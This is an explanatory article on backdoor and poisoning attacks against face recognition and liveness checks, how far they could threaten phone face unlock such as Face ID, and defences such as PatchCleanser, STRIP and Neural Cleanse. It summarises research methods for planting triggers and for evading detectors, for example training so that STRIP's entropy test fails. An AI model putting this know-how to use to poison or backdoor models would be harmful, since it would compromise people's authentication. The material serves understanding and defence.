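Which videos were poisoned mattered far more than how many, at least up to 40%. Choosing them also requires more access, because the attacker has to see most of the training data first. When 30% or 40% were poisoned, accuracy on ordinary videos fell from about 99% to between 96% and 98%. On a different kind of video network, even random selection succeeded more than 90% of the time with the stronger flicker, so some designs are much easier to poison.

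A separate face recognition network identified every face correctly despite the flicker, but this was an easy test because the network chose among only 50 people and had trained on other frames from the same recordings. The liveness network had not trained on the people in the replayed videos, so one trigger could work for many victims, though the attacker would still need a recording of each. Guo and colleagues added the flicker to video files and left a physical version, perhaps using altered lighting, for later work.

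*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes an attack that needs no added pattern. The attacker picks one fake, such as a face photographed from a screen, and uses a neural network to hide its facial features in pictures of live people. These pictures look almost unchanged and keep the label "live". A liveness check trained on them should then accept the chosen fake and still reject others.

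On the SiW collection, the attack succeeded every time against two liveness methods, but only after the attacker replaced pictures at rates of 50% and 60%. The average error rate on ordinary tests also rose from 12.68% to 19.06% for one method, which an operator might notice, but fell slightly for the other. On a second collection, OULU-NPU, the attack's success rate reached only 43.33% at a replacement rate of 80%. Each experiment used a single fake face as its trigger, so the results don't show whether the attacker could then present other victims' faces.

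All of these checks rely on ordinary colour pictures or video. Le Roux and colleagues list their use of simple classifiers for their own two liveness networks among the study's main limitations, because they had no access to the private data and specialised methods that companies use. A stronger check might stop more of the triggers aimed at other components and might also be harder to poison, but they tested neither possibility.

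## What the example would require of a real phone

Face ID, the face-unlock system on Apple's iPhones and some iPads, uses infrared light and the shape of the face instead of ordinary colour pictures, so it is harder to fool with a printed pattern. Apple publishes an outline of the design but not the networks, which makes it hard for outsiders to inspect them for a backdoor.

### What Face ID records and compares

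According to Apple's *Biometric security*, when the phone wakes, the camera system looks for a face and checks that its eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects thousands of infrared dots and uses them to build a depth map, which records distance instead of colour at each point. It also takes a flat infrared image. To make forgery harder, the system randomly varies the sequence of flat images and depth maps and projects a dot pattern specific to that device. An old recording would therefore probably have the wrong sequence, and one made for another phone would have the wrong dots.

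The phone digitally signs these captures and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a part of the chip isolated from the main processor. Protected neural-network hardware there turns them into what Apple calls a mathematical representation, apparently an embedding, and compares it with those stored at enrolment. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, an additional network is trained to resist spoofing with photographs and masks. The stored data never leaves the device.

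Face ID also adjusts to a changing face. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a face narrowly fails and the user enters the passcode straight away, Face ID takes another capture and adds it, again for a limited time. These limits should slow the kind of template poisoning that Lovisotto and colleagues studied, although Apple doesn't say how many matches it allows.

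Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone at less than 1 in 1 million, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. The chance is higher for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode. If five strangers each tried once, the chance that one of them would get in is about 1 in 200,000, assuming 1 in 1 million per attempt.

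The limit on attempts also makes it difficult to work out a pattern on the victim's own phone. Sharif and colleagues needed far more than five queries to fool a commercial service, even though it returned a confidence score each time. A locked phone only accepts or refuses a face, and it stops checking after five refusals. An attacker would have to finish the pattern elsewhere before trying it on the phone.

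### What would have to be true

For a square of noise to unlock a stranger's iPhone, four things would have to hold at once:

1. The infrared image or the depth map contains the pattern.
2. Somebody has altered the face-matching network, either during training or before Apple signed the software.
3. The altered network matches the pattern with the record of an owner it has never seen.
4. The attention check and the antispoofing network let the pattern through.

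Most triggers in published experiments are colours in an ordinary photograph. Infrared light reflects differently from visible light, so two inks that look quite different to a person can look much the same to an infrared camera, and a colourful noise pattern might show up as a nearly blank sheet. Its depth map would show only a flat surface. On a face, the tip of the nose is closer to the camera than the cheeks, and the cheeks are closer than the ears. On a sheet of paper held straight, every point is at almost the same distance, and tilting the sheet only makes the distance change evenly from one edge to the other. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* likewise says that photographs contain no depth information.

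An attacker could get round this by designing the trigger for the sensor, such as a pattern visible in infrared or an object with a particular shape. Someone wearing it on their face would still show the camera a real nose and cheeks. Such a trigger would be closer to the glasses and stickers of the poisoning experiments than to the printed square in the story.

The attention check should also stop a bare square of noise, which has no eyes, before the phone measures depth. A person wearing a trigger could pass it by looking at the phone. The check is meant to stop someone from unlocking a phone while its owner is asleep or looking away, and it doesn't identify whose eyes are open. Users can also switch it off, and it switches off automatically with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind users.

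Altering the network by data poisoning looks difficult. Apple says it developed the matching networks with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies with consenting participants. Someone who posts altered photographs on the web can't supply infrared and depth images of that kind. Even at the low poisoning rate that worked for Le Roux and colleagues, an attacker would have to poison 500,000 of a billion training images. That figure is only a rough guide, but an attack on that scale would probably come from an insider or a compromised data supplier rather than a prankster.

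Editing the finished network would take fewer resources, as Zehavi and colleagues showed by changing a single layer. The attacker would have to get to the file before Apple signs it. Apple's platform security guide (2024) describes secure boot, the signed system volume and secure software updates, which are all meant to keep unapproved software off the device. Installing an update also requires the owner's passcode. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since Apple signed it, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor added earlier.

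Even if the network were clean on the day of purchase, a later update could replace it. Apple said in 2017 that it might update the networks over time, as reported in Help Net Security's *How Apple’s Face ID works, learns, and protects*. Apple said then that the phone kept encrypted enrolment images so that it could run them through a new network. Apple now says that Face ID discards face images as soon as it has calculated the representation.

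An insider who can change Face ID's software before it is signed may have easier options than putting a backdoor in a neural network, such as altering the ordinary code that decides whether two representations match. But a backdoor in the network would be harder to spot, because nobody can read a few million altered weights the way a colleague can read a changed line of code.

The hardest requirement is probably that the pattern open any owner's phone. Apple says the phone compares a stored representation with a new one, so the geometry that limits a master key should apply here too. Le Roux and colleagues tried to make a master key and largely failed on modern extractors, even though those systems used far looser thresholds than a false match rate of 1 in 1 million implies. An all-to-one backdoor would not help, because the phone's owner hasn't enrolled with the trigger.

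Finally, the antispoofing network would have to accept the result. Even the simple liveness checks in Le Roux and colleagues' systems stopped most small noise patches. An insider could perhaps alter both networks, but somebody might notice the second change.

### Whether anyone has done it

There is no publicly known demonstration of such a backdoor in Face ID or any other phone's face unlock. The noise pattern is best read as an illustration that combines results from several experiments.

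The closest statements by researchers concern other systems. In Vice's *How to Turn a Pair of Glasses Into an AI-Fooling Spy Tool*, a researcher from Chen and colleagues' study calls its reading glasses a "backdoor key" and says that the wearer could pass as a film star or the head of a company. He was talking about a network, not a phone, and it had been trained to name a set of people that included the target. A reader's comment below Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (2023) says that Zehavi and colleagues mention Face ID as an example of open-set recognition. The reader worries that merging two people's identities could give one of them access to the other's device. That attack uses the two people's own faces, without an added pattern.

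The University of Chicago's *Computer Scientists Design Method to Close Backdoors in AI-Based Security*, from around 2019, says that no criminal use of these backdoors had been documented either. This is limited evidence that no such crimes had occurred, both because of its age and because the owner of a phone with a well-made backdoor would notice nothing.

### Phones with an ordinary camera

Many other phones use the front camera alone, and for most of these an attacker doesn't need a backdoor. Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested 208 phones since October 2022 by holding up a printed photograph of the owner. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that 133 of them, or 64%, unlocked. The share was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. These percentages depend on which models the laboratory tested each year, so they don't establish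 a trend, but they show that the problem isn't confined to a few old handsets.

Speight describes Face ID as "much harder to trick". An earlier Which? report is more specific. Axworthy, in *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, writes that no printed photograph had fooled Face ID in the organisation's tests. The Dutch Consumers' Association got similar results. It tested 133 phones that had come in since June 2023 and were still on sale, and photographs opened 92 of them, or 69%. Apple and Google were the only brands whose face unlock was safe on every device, according to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026). (The number 133 appears in both sets of results by coincidence. In the British tests it is the number of phones that failed.)

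The Samsung S25 Ultra failed the Dutch test despite its €1,250 price. Samsung's later Galaxy S26 series passed the Which? test. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also passed it without a depth camera, so measuring depth isn't the only way to reject a photograph. Speight attributes the Pixels' security to machine learning.

The results may also depend on how the tester prints and holds the photograph. HMD Global, which makes Nokia phones, told Which? that it had found no problem with printed pictures in its own testing, although two Nokia models failed in the Which? laboratory.

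Several manufacturers replied that they offer face unlock for convenience. Android, the operating system on the affected phones, sorts biometric systems into classes by how often they accept a fake. Axworthy puts the limit at 7% for Class 3, the most secure, while a Class 1 system may accept fakes 20% of the time or more. Android doesn't let other companies' apps use a Class 1 system for signing in or confirming important actions, so a thief with a photograph usually couldn't make a bank transfer. The thief could still read messages, look through photos and send emails from the owner's account, and access to that account is often enough to reset other passwords.

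Even a 7% success rate matters if someone can try repeatedly. Five attempts, if independent, would succeed at least once 30% of the time.

The photograph test is nearly the reverse of the noise example. The attacker needs no access to the model but does need a picture of the owner, and that picture would not unlock anyone else's phone. A T-shirt printed with the owner's face would be the same kind of attack. A face detector may well find the printed face, since it looks for an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. But folds in the cloth would distort the features, and a depth camera would measure the shape of the wearer's chest instead of a face.

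These phones would also be easier targets for a real backdoor. Their cameras record printed colours that Face ID's infrared sensor might miss, and a liveness check that accepts a paper photograph may also accept a printed patch. The attacker would still have to alter the network before the manufacturer shipped it and make the trigger match owners who enrol later. That effort would make sense only for someone who wanted to open many phones without knowing whose they were, since a picture found online could open the phone of a known owner.

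### Skipping the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds the software a prepared picture or video in place of what the camera records. This avoids the losses from printing, angle and lighting, so the high success rates of purely digital experiments become realistic again.

The main targets are remote identity checks, in which a bank or government office asks a new customer to film their own face. A dishonest customer controls the phone or computer that does the filming. A thief with a stolen phone, by contrast, doesn't control the software that runs the face unlock. Face ID also protects the connection between the sensor and the Secure Enclave and signs its captures, so a substituted picture would lack a valid signature. An app that relies on Face ID receives only the result of the match, so it never handles a picture that somebody could replace. An app that takes its own video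 of the user doesn't have this protection.

An ordinary liveness check may not help much here, because an injected video of a real person may show no signs of paper, screens or masks. Defenders therefore also try to verify where the picture came from, for example by having the camera sign its output or by checking for a response that could not have been recorded in advance, such as the reflection of a random sequence of coloured light from the screen.

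Separate standards cover the two problems. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard, sets out how to test a system against fakes shown to the camera. A laboratory reports the error rate for each kind of fake separately:

error rate for one kind of fake = fakes of that kind accepted as genuine / all fakes of that kind presented

Suppose a system accepts 2 of 100 printed photographs and 30 of 100 silicone masks. An attacker would choose a mask, so the relevant rate is 30%, not the 16% average. The laboratory also reports how often the system rejects genuine users, because a system could stop every fake by rejecting everyone. The European standards body CEN published a technical specification covering injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

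Phone makers can also follow a voluntary standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Axworthy says it allows a two-dimensional system to be fooled at most once in 50,000 attempts. That limit is so much stricter than Android's 7% that it probably refers to strangers who match by accident rather than to deliberate fakes.

A phone could pass all of these tests, with photographs, masks and injected videos, and still unlock for a trigger that the laboratory didn't know to try.

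## Screening the picture before the model decides

Even a trigger that no laboratory has tested for must reach the model in a picture. Software can examine or alter each incoming picture, as a liveness check does, without changing the model or knowing what the trigger looks like. One approach is to hide parts of the picture and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Hiding every place where a patch could be

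*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that works with any image classifier. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and chooses a set of masks (blank rectangles) so that at least one completely hides any patch up to that size. The classifier then labels a separate copy of the picture with each mask applied. If a patch was forcing the answer, at least one copy no longer shows it, and the label for that copy is probably correct. It is hard to tell which copy that is, because an attacker who knows about the defence can influence the labels for all the others.

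Suppose the picture is a strip of six pixels and the patch is two pixels wide. Five masks of the same width cover every position the patch could take. The strip shows a cat, and the attacker has put a toaster patch on pixels 5 and 6.

| First mask hides | First answer | Answers after adding each of the five masks in turn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | toaster | – | majority |
| 2–3 | toaster | – | majority |
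| 3–4 | toaster | – | majority |
| 4–5 | lamp | lamp, lamp, lamp, lamp, cat | discarded |
| 5–6 | cat | cat, cat, cat, cat, cat | returned |

If all the first answers agree, PatchCleanser returns that answer. Here they disagree, so it tests each minority answer by adding a second mask. The mask on pixels 4 and 5 hides half the patch, and the other half happens to produce "lamp". Adding the mask on pixels 5 and 6 hides the rest and changes the answer to "cat", so PatchCleanser discards "lamp". The mask on pixels 5 and 6 hides the whole patch by itself, so adding a second mask doesn't change the answer, and PatchCleanser returns "cat". If every minority answer changes under some second mask, it returns the majority answer.

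### Why no patch of that size can change the answer

The guarantee depends on a test that the defender runs on a clean picture with a known label. The classifier must give the right label under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are in the same place. Suppose the cat picture passes. For any patch of the assumed size or smaller, there is a mask M that hides it, and under M the patched picture is identical to the clean one. PatchCleanser can return an answer in three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one:

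1. If the first round is unanimous, the answer must be "cat", because the copy under M gives "cat".
2. If a minority answer is wrong, its second round includes M. Adding M leaves a clean picture under two masks, which the classifier labels "cat", so the wrong answer can't be unanimous and PatchCleanser discards it.
3. If the majority answer is wrong, the "cat" from M is a minority answer. All its second-round copies are clean pictures under two masks, so they all give "cat", and PatchCleanser returns a correct minority answer before it can fall back on the majority.

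The proof holds regardless of what the patch looks like or how much the attacker knows. Its only condition on the classifier is that it passes the test, so the proof should also cover a small backdoor trigger in an altered model, although Xiang and colleagues evaluated only ordinary classifiers.

### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass. With a vision transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The best earlier defence in the comparison certified 26.0%. PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of unpatched pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without a defence.

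The masks have to be larger than the patch, because using one for every possible position would take too long. If each mask starts s pixels after the previous one and the patch is p pixels wide, the mask must be at least this wide:

m = p + s − 1

A patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel-wide picture is 32 pixels wide. With six masks along each side, spaced 33 pixels apart, each mask is 64 pixels wide. One mask hides about 8% of the picture, and the classifier has to give the right label with two masks in place. Using fewer masks saves time but makes each one larger. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per picture. The fastest setting took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures.

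The defender also has to guess the patch size in advance, and the guarantee doesn't hold for anything larger. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture. With a real camera, an attacker may be able to exceed the assumed size by holding the sticker closer.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues needed masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the picture, and certified accuracy on 500 pictures was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square patch. For two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%.

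### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to models that list several objects in one picture, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels. Later that year, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch. CertMask uses a single round of masks, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, not its square. The masks overlap so that a chosen number of them, k, hide any patch. If the model's answers disagree, CertMask returns the label that appears exactly k times, or the most common label if no label does.

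This voting rule seems to leave a gap. Suppose two of twelve masks hide the patch completely, and the model labels both masked copies "cat". A third mask hides half the patch, which is enough to restore "cat", and the model labels the other nine copies "toaster". No label appears exactly twice, so CertMask returns "toaster". The paper's theorems concern how many masks it takes to hide a patch and don't rule out this case.

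A single round can guarantee that the answers will disagree, which is enough to raise an alarm. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, Minority Reports, an older defence that only raises an alarm, certified up to 74.3% of pictures, close to CertMask's 75.5%. CertMask's figure is the highest reported, but it probably isn't a like-for-like improvement on 62.1%.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different limitation of PatchCleanser, whose test needs a clean picture with a known label. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the defence will hold but doesn't certify the picture in front of the camera. Using the classifier's own answer as the label doesn't help, because a picture with an effective patch always fails the test. The classifier answers "toaster" without a mask and "cat" under M.

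MRCert instead looks for a first mask after which no combination of three more masks changes the answer. If it finds one, it certifies that no patch has changed the answer, provided the picture contains at most one patch of the assumed size. The certificate doesn't show that the classifier would have labelled the clean picture correctly.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with two other defences on ImageNet. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply double masking to a network's internal features as well as to the picture. VOT-CrossCert belongs to a family of defences that classify many small parts of a picture and combine the results. The table gives the results of all three defences for a 32-pixel patch. The last column counts the pictures that each defence can certify both before and after an attacker adds a patch.

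| Defence | Correct on clean pictures | Certified when clean | Certified before and after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | not possible |
| VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The researchers then attacked 500 pictures with patches of this size, and the undefended classifier got every one wrong. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% and MRCert for 49.0%, but only MRCert could certify any of its answers, 24.8% in all. An operator who only wants as many correct answers as possible would do better with PatchCURE. MRCert is more useful where a person can check the pictures it doesn't certify. Certifying the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 pictures took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

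Results on ImageNet may not hold for other kinds of pictures. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of traffic-sign pictures with one classifier and 4.8% with another, because the classifiers often misread signs with a mask over them. Training the classifiers to read masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

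### Faces, and triggers too large to hide

Face verification has two answers, match and no match, so in principle double masking could protect it too. If a stranger's face doesn't match under any pair of masks, adding a small patch can't make it match. But double masking might also lock out the owner. If a mask over the eyes turns a match into "no match", and no second mask changes it back, PatchCleanser returns "no match". The masking studies tested classifiers, so they don't show how often this would happen.

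Masking is also poorly suited to wide triggers. A square mask large enough to hide a pair of glasses would also hide much of the face. If the trigger covers the whole picture, like the faint wave that Le Roux and colleagues used or the noise that Chen and colleagues blended over photographs, no mask can hide it without hiding everything. Most of the pattern remains in every masked copy, so the model may give the attacker's answer for all of them. PatchCleanser would treat that agreement as a sign that the picture is clean and return the attacker's answer after the first round.

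### Blending the picture with others

A whole-image trigger can still be detected because it makes the model ignore everything else in the picture. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blend each incoming picture with several clean ones. The model should be unsure about a ship blended with a dog. If the ship picture contains a trigger that survives the blending, the model still confidently gives the attacker's answer.

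They measure this uncertainty using entropy, averaged over N blends:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙ,ᵢ · log₂ yₙ,ᵢ

Here yₙ,ᵢ is the probability that the model gives class i for blend n. With three classes, probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% give an entropy of 1.5, while 99%, 0.5% and 0.5% give 0.09. STRIP flags the picture if H is below a threshold. The defender can set the threshold using only clean pictures. They measure the entropy of these pictures, fit a bell curve, and put the threshold where it will flag a tolerable share of them, such as 1%.

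The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends. Ten confident answers naming ten different classes would also give an entropy close to zero. STRIP therefore depends both on the trigger surviving the blending and on blends of clean pictures confusing the model. This may be why it did slightly worse on handwritten digits, where clean pictures had an average entropy of about 0.2, compared with about 1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

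With 100 blends per picture and a threshold that flagged 1% of clean pictures, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a small square trigger. It missed none of the triggered pictures from CIFAR-10 or a collection of traffic signs. It also detected a faint cartoon cat blended over the whole picture at α = 0.3, although the margin was small. The highest entropy with the cat was 0.0024, and the lowest without it was 0.0035. On the traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6.

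An attacker can get around STRIP by making the trigger work only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that succeeded 98.2% of the time on seven classes of object and less than 20% of the time on two others. They acknowledge that STRIP can't reliably detect such a trigger without examples of it.

An attacker who controls the training data can also add blends of triggered pictures with random labels, which trains the model to give uncertain predictions for such blends. In Gao and colleagues' test, this made the entropies of clean and triggered pictures overlap, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But it also raised the entropy of clean pictures above 3, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, which a defender would notice. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) avoids this by adding terms to the training loss that keep both entropies close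 to those of a normal model, and its trigger still worked 95.16% of the time. In a small test in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP couldn't distinguish 20 pictures with an invisible trigger from the same pictures without it.

STRIP might also detect an adversarial patch that overrides any scene, but Gao and colleagues tested it only on backdoors in closed-set classifiers. An open-set face extractor returns an embedding without class probabilities, so a defender would have to measure how far the embedding moves instead.

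Gao and colleagues also describe an earlier defence, SentiNet, which finds the region of a picture that most influences the model's answer, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. If the model gives those pictures the same answer, the region probably contains a patch or a trigger. Like masking, this works less well when the trigger is large.

### Asking other models whether a face looks suspicious

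*From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes TrueBiometric, a defence designed for backdoors in face recognition. Five vision-language models check each picture for a possible trigger, such as a sticker, a patterned mask or unusual make-up, and the system flags the picture if a majority find one. If each model were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time. The errors may not be independent, though, because all five models could miss the same natural-looking make-up.

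The system doesn't throw a flagged picture away. It looks for a small change that restores the correct identity:

find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) = y

This is the search for an adversarial example with the correct identity, y, as the target. The change neutralises the trigger but may leave it visible. TrueBiometric applies the same two steps to the training data and to pictures taken when the system is in use. Correction should be easier in training, because the researchers assume a clean-label attack, which leaves the correct name on each poisoned picture, whereas in use the system doesn't yet know who is in front of the camera.

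Wahida and colleagues report that, in their own tests on three datasets, TrueBiometric detected and corrected poisoned pictures with 100% accuracy, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. These results don't show that the defence would catch a trigger chosen to avoid it. An attacker could choose glasses that many people wear, or alter the picture to mislead the five models, much as Jia and colleagues made commercial models misdescribe pictures. Running five large models for every attempt would also be demanding on a phone that keeps face data on the device, as the iPhone does.

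### Looking for unusual contrast

An adversarial patch often contains stronger contrasts than its surroundings. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, use this to protect networks that detect people. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense, separates a greyscale copy of the picture into detail at different scales using a wavelet transform. For two neighbouring pixels a and b, the simplest step is:

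average part = (a + b) / √2

detail part = (b − a) / √2

Two skin pixels with brightness 100 and 104 have a detail part of 2.8, while two noise pixels at 30 and 200 have a detail part of 120. Repeating the step on the average parts measures coarser detail, so the method can find broad blotches as well as fine noise. The method marks areas where the detail exceeds a threshold at any scale and blurs them in the original picture. The resulting picture goes to an existing detector trained to resist faint perturbations, which can handle some patterns too weak to cross the threshold.

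Zhang and colleagues tested this combination against attackers who knew about the defence and designed their patterns to evade it. They report average precision 21.73% better than that of earlier defences. It also worked against patterns covering a whole garment, which would be hard to mask. Ordinary clothes with bold prints can contain similar detail, so lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would also blur more harmless clothing.

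The tests didn't include backdoors or face recognition. A square of random noise like the one in the face-unlock example would probably exceed the threshold. But someone who plants a backdoor can choose any pattern, and a faint wave or ordinary make-up may contain no more contrast than the face itself.

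## Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger

A trigger that looks like ordinary make-up is hard to spot in a picture, but the model may still respond to it unusually. A defender who has the finished model can therefore look for the trigger before anyone relies on the model. The usual method is to search for an adversarial patch that works on the suspect model and see whether one is too easy to find.

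### The smallest pattern that forces each answer

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for classifiers. The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but no example of the trigger.

Making a clean model label everyone else's picture as "Maria" requires a large change to the pictures, because one pattern has to override the features of many different faces. If an attacker has planted a backdoor with Maria as its target, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The smallest pattern that produces "Maria" should then be much smaller than the one for any other person.

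For each class t, the program searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m:

minimise over m and Δ: Σₓ ℓ( f( (1 − m) · x + m · Δ ), t ) + λ · |m|

Attackers use this same blend to stamp a trigger onto training pictures, but the defender doesn't know the pattern and has to find it. Each entry of the mask lies between 0, which keeps the original pixel, and 1, which replaces it. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its entries, so 25 fully replaced pixels count the same as 50 half-replaced ones. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search to find the smallest mask it can that still sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to class t.

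After repeating this for every class, the defender has a list of mask sizes s and looks for one that is abnormally small:

MAD = median of | sᵢ − median(s) |

score = | sᵢ − median(s) | / ( 1.4826 × MAD )

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. If the mask sizes follow a bell curve, the constant 1.4826 makes the score roughly equal to a number of standard deviations. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its score exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize five people.

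| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median (100) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 95 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Carla | 105 | 5 | 0.7 |
| David | 110 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Maria | 20 | 80 | 10.8 |

The median of the distances is 5, so Maria's score is 80 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 10.8. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed her, because her own small mask lowers the mean to 86 and raises the standard deviation to 33.4. That leaves her only 1.98 standard deviations from the mean.

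### Results on face models

Wang and colleagues tried the method on four backdoored face classifiers and on others for digits and traffic signs. They planted two of the face backdoors themselves by data poisoning, with a small white square in the corner of the picture as the trigger. The other two came from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, whose method computes the trigger from the model's own neurons. All four triggers worked at least 97% of the time.

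| Model | People it knows | Size of the real trigger | Size of the recovered mask | Other people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

The test flagged the attacker's target in every model. In the two poisoned models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the real trigger. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere and looked different, because the search had found a smaller pattern that exploited the same weakness. A recovered pattern is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but it may differ from the trigger the attacker will carry.

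The 23 false alarms on YouTube Face are less surprising than they look. A bell curve would put about 29 of 1,283 people more than two standard deviations below the middle. (The clean version of that model raised no alarm, though, so chance may not be the whole explanation.)

Wang and colleagues also replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, similar to the one in the face-unlock example. The test still detected the backdoor in all four models they tried, including both poisoned face models. The method therefore works best on a closed-set classifier with a small noise trigger.

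The search is slow when there are many classes. It took 14.6 seconds per person on YouTube Face, or 5.2 hours in total, and could take 17 days on the largest models. Stopping early for people whose masks stayed large cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. But some backdoors work only when particular people carry the trigger. Finding those means searching every pair of wearer and target, which would take about 278 days for 1,283 people at the same speed. Wang and colleagues suggest testing people in groups to reduce this time, but they didn't evaluate the method in detail.

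An attacker can also evade the test by planting triggers for so many targets that small masks become normal and none stands out. The test still worked with up to 375 separate targets in YouTube Face and 24 in PubFig.

### Why open-set models and whole-image triggers escape

The method searches class by class, but an open-set extractor no longer has a list of classes after training. The defender could instead look for the smallest pattern that makes different people match one another, as an all-to-one trigger does. That search returns only one pattern size, so the defender has no others to compare it with. Finding such a pattern is also weak evidence of a hidden trigger by itself, because the printed masks of the FIBA attack made different people match on unaltered extractors.

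A network that answers only "match" or "no match", like the one with the Master Key backdoor, has only two classes, which is too few for this test. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and both score 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. This is well below the threshold of 2. For example, with masks of 20 and 100, the median is 60 and both distances are 40. The same applies to a liveness check that sorts faces into live and fake.

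Whole-image triggers break a different assumption, that the trigger is small. In a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, an opaque patch 15 pixels wide has a mask size of 225. A faint wave with α = 0.3 over the whole crop has a mask size of 3,763, nearly 17 times as large, even though it is harder for a person to notice. The search may find a mask that size or smaller for a person with no trigger, in which case the target's mask doesn't look unusually small.

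Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they enlarged a white square on traffic signs. Once the square was more than 14 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide picture, about a fifth of the area, the target's mask was as large as the others. On YouTube Face, they could still detect triggers covering 39% of the picture, because the model distinguishes so many people that forcing any name other than the target's takes a larger mask. A large trigger can also be detected if the model responds to a smaller part of it, as the two models with computed triggers did.

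### Searching for objects that people wear

A recovered pattern usually looks like a scatter of coloured pixels, which is of little help to a guard who wants to know what to look for. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* adds a step that looks for a matching object. (The researchers first published the study at a conference in 2021 and posted a copy online in 2025, so its comparisons are old.)

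The program starts with a search much like the one in *Neural Cleanse*. It adds a total-variation penalty, which favours solid shapes over scattered dots:

minimise over v: average over x of [ ℓ( f(x + v), t ) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · |v| ]

The defender also has 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches in various colours. For each picture, the program finds the position and size at which the object best resembles the recovered pattern v. It then pastes the object onto clean faces at that position and size, and counts how many of the faces the network identifies as the target. The program ranks the objects by this count, highest first.

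The researchers tested this on 50 networks trained to recognise 1,283 people, each network with a different accessory as its trigger. The defender's collection contained similar objects, such as another model of red sunglasses, but not the triggers themselves. In 74% of the networks, an object of the right kind and colour was among the first five suggestions. The figure was 56% for a brute-force search that tried every object at many positions and sizes. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection lowered these figures to 68% and 38%.

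The object the program suggested often worked as a trigger even when it was the wrong one. In 92% of the networks, the suggested trigger fooled the network more than 80% of the time, which suggests that these networks had learned to respond to a range of accessories. Pairs of objects were harder to find. The right pair was among the first five suggestions for only two of ten networks, and brute force never found it.

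The 74% figure applies when the defender already knows that the network has a backdoor and who its target is. Deciding whether a network has a backdoor went much worse. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the researchers raised an alarm if any object fooled a network more than 80% of the time for any target. This caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 2% of the alarms would be right.

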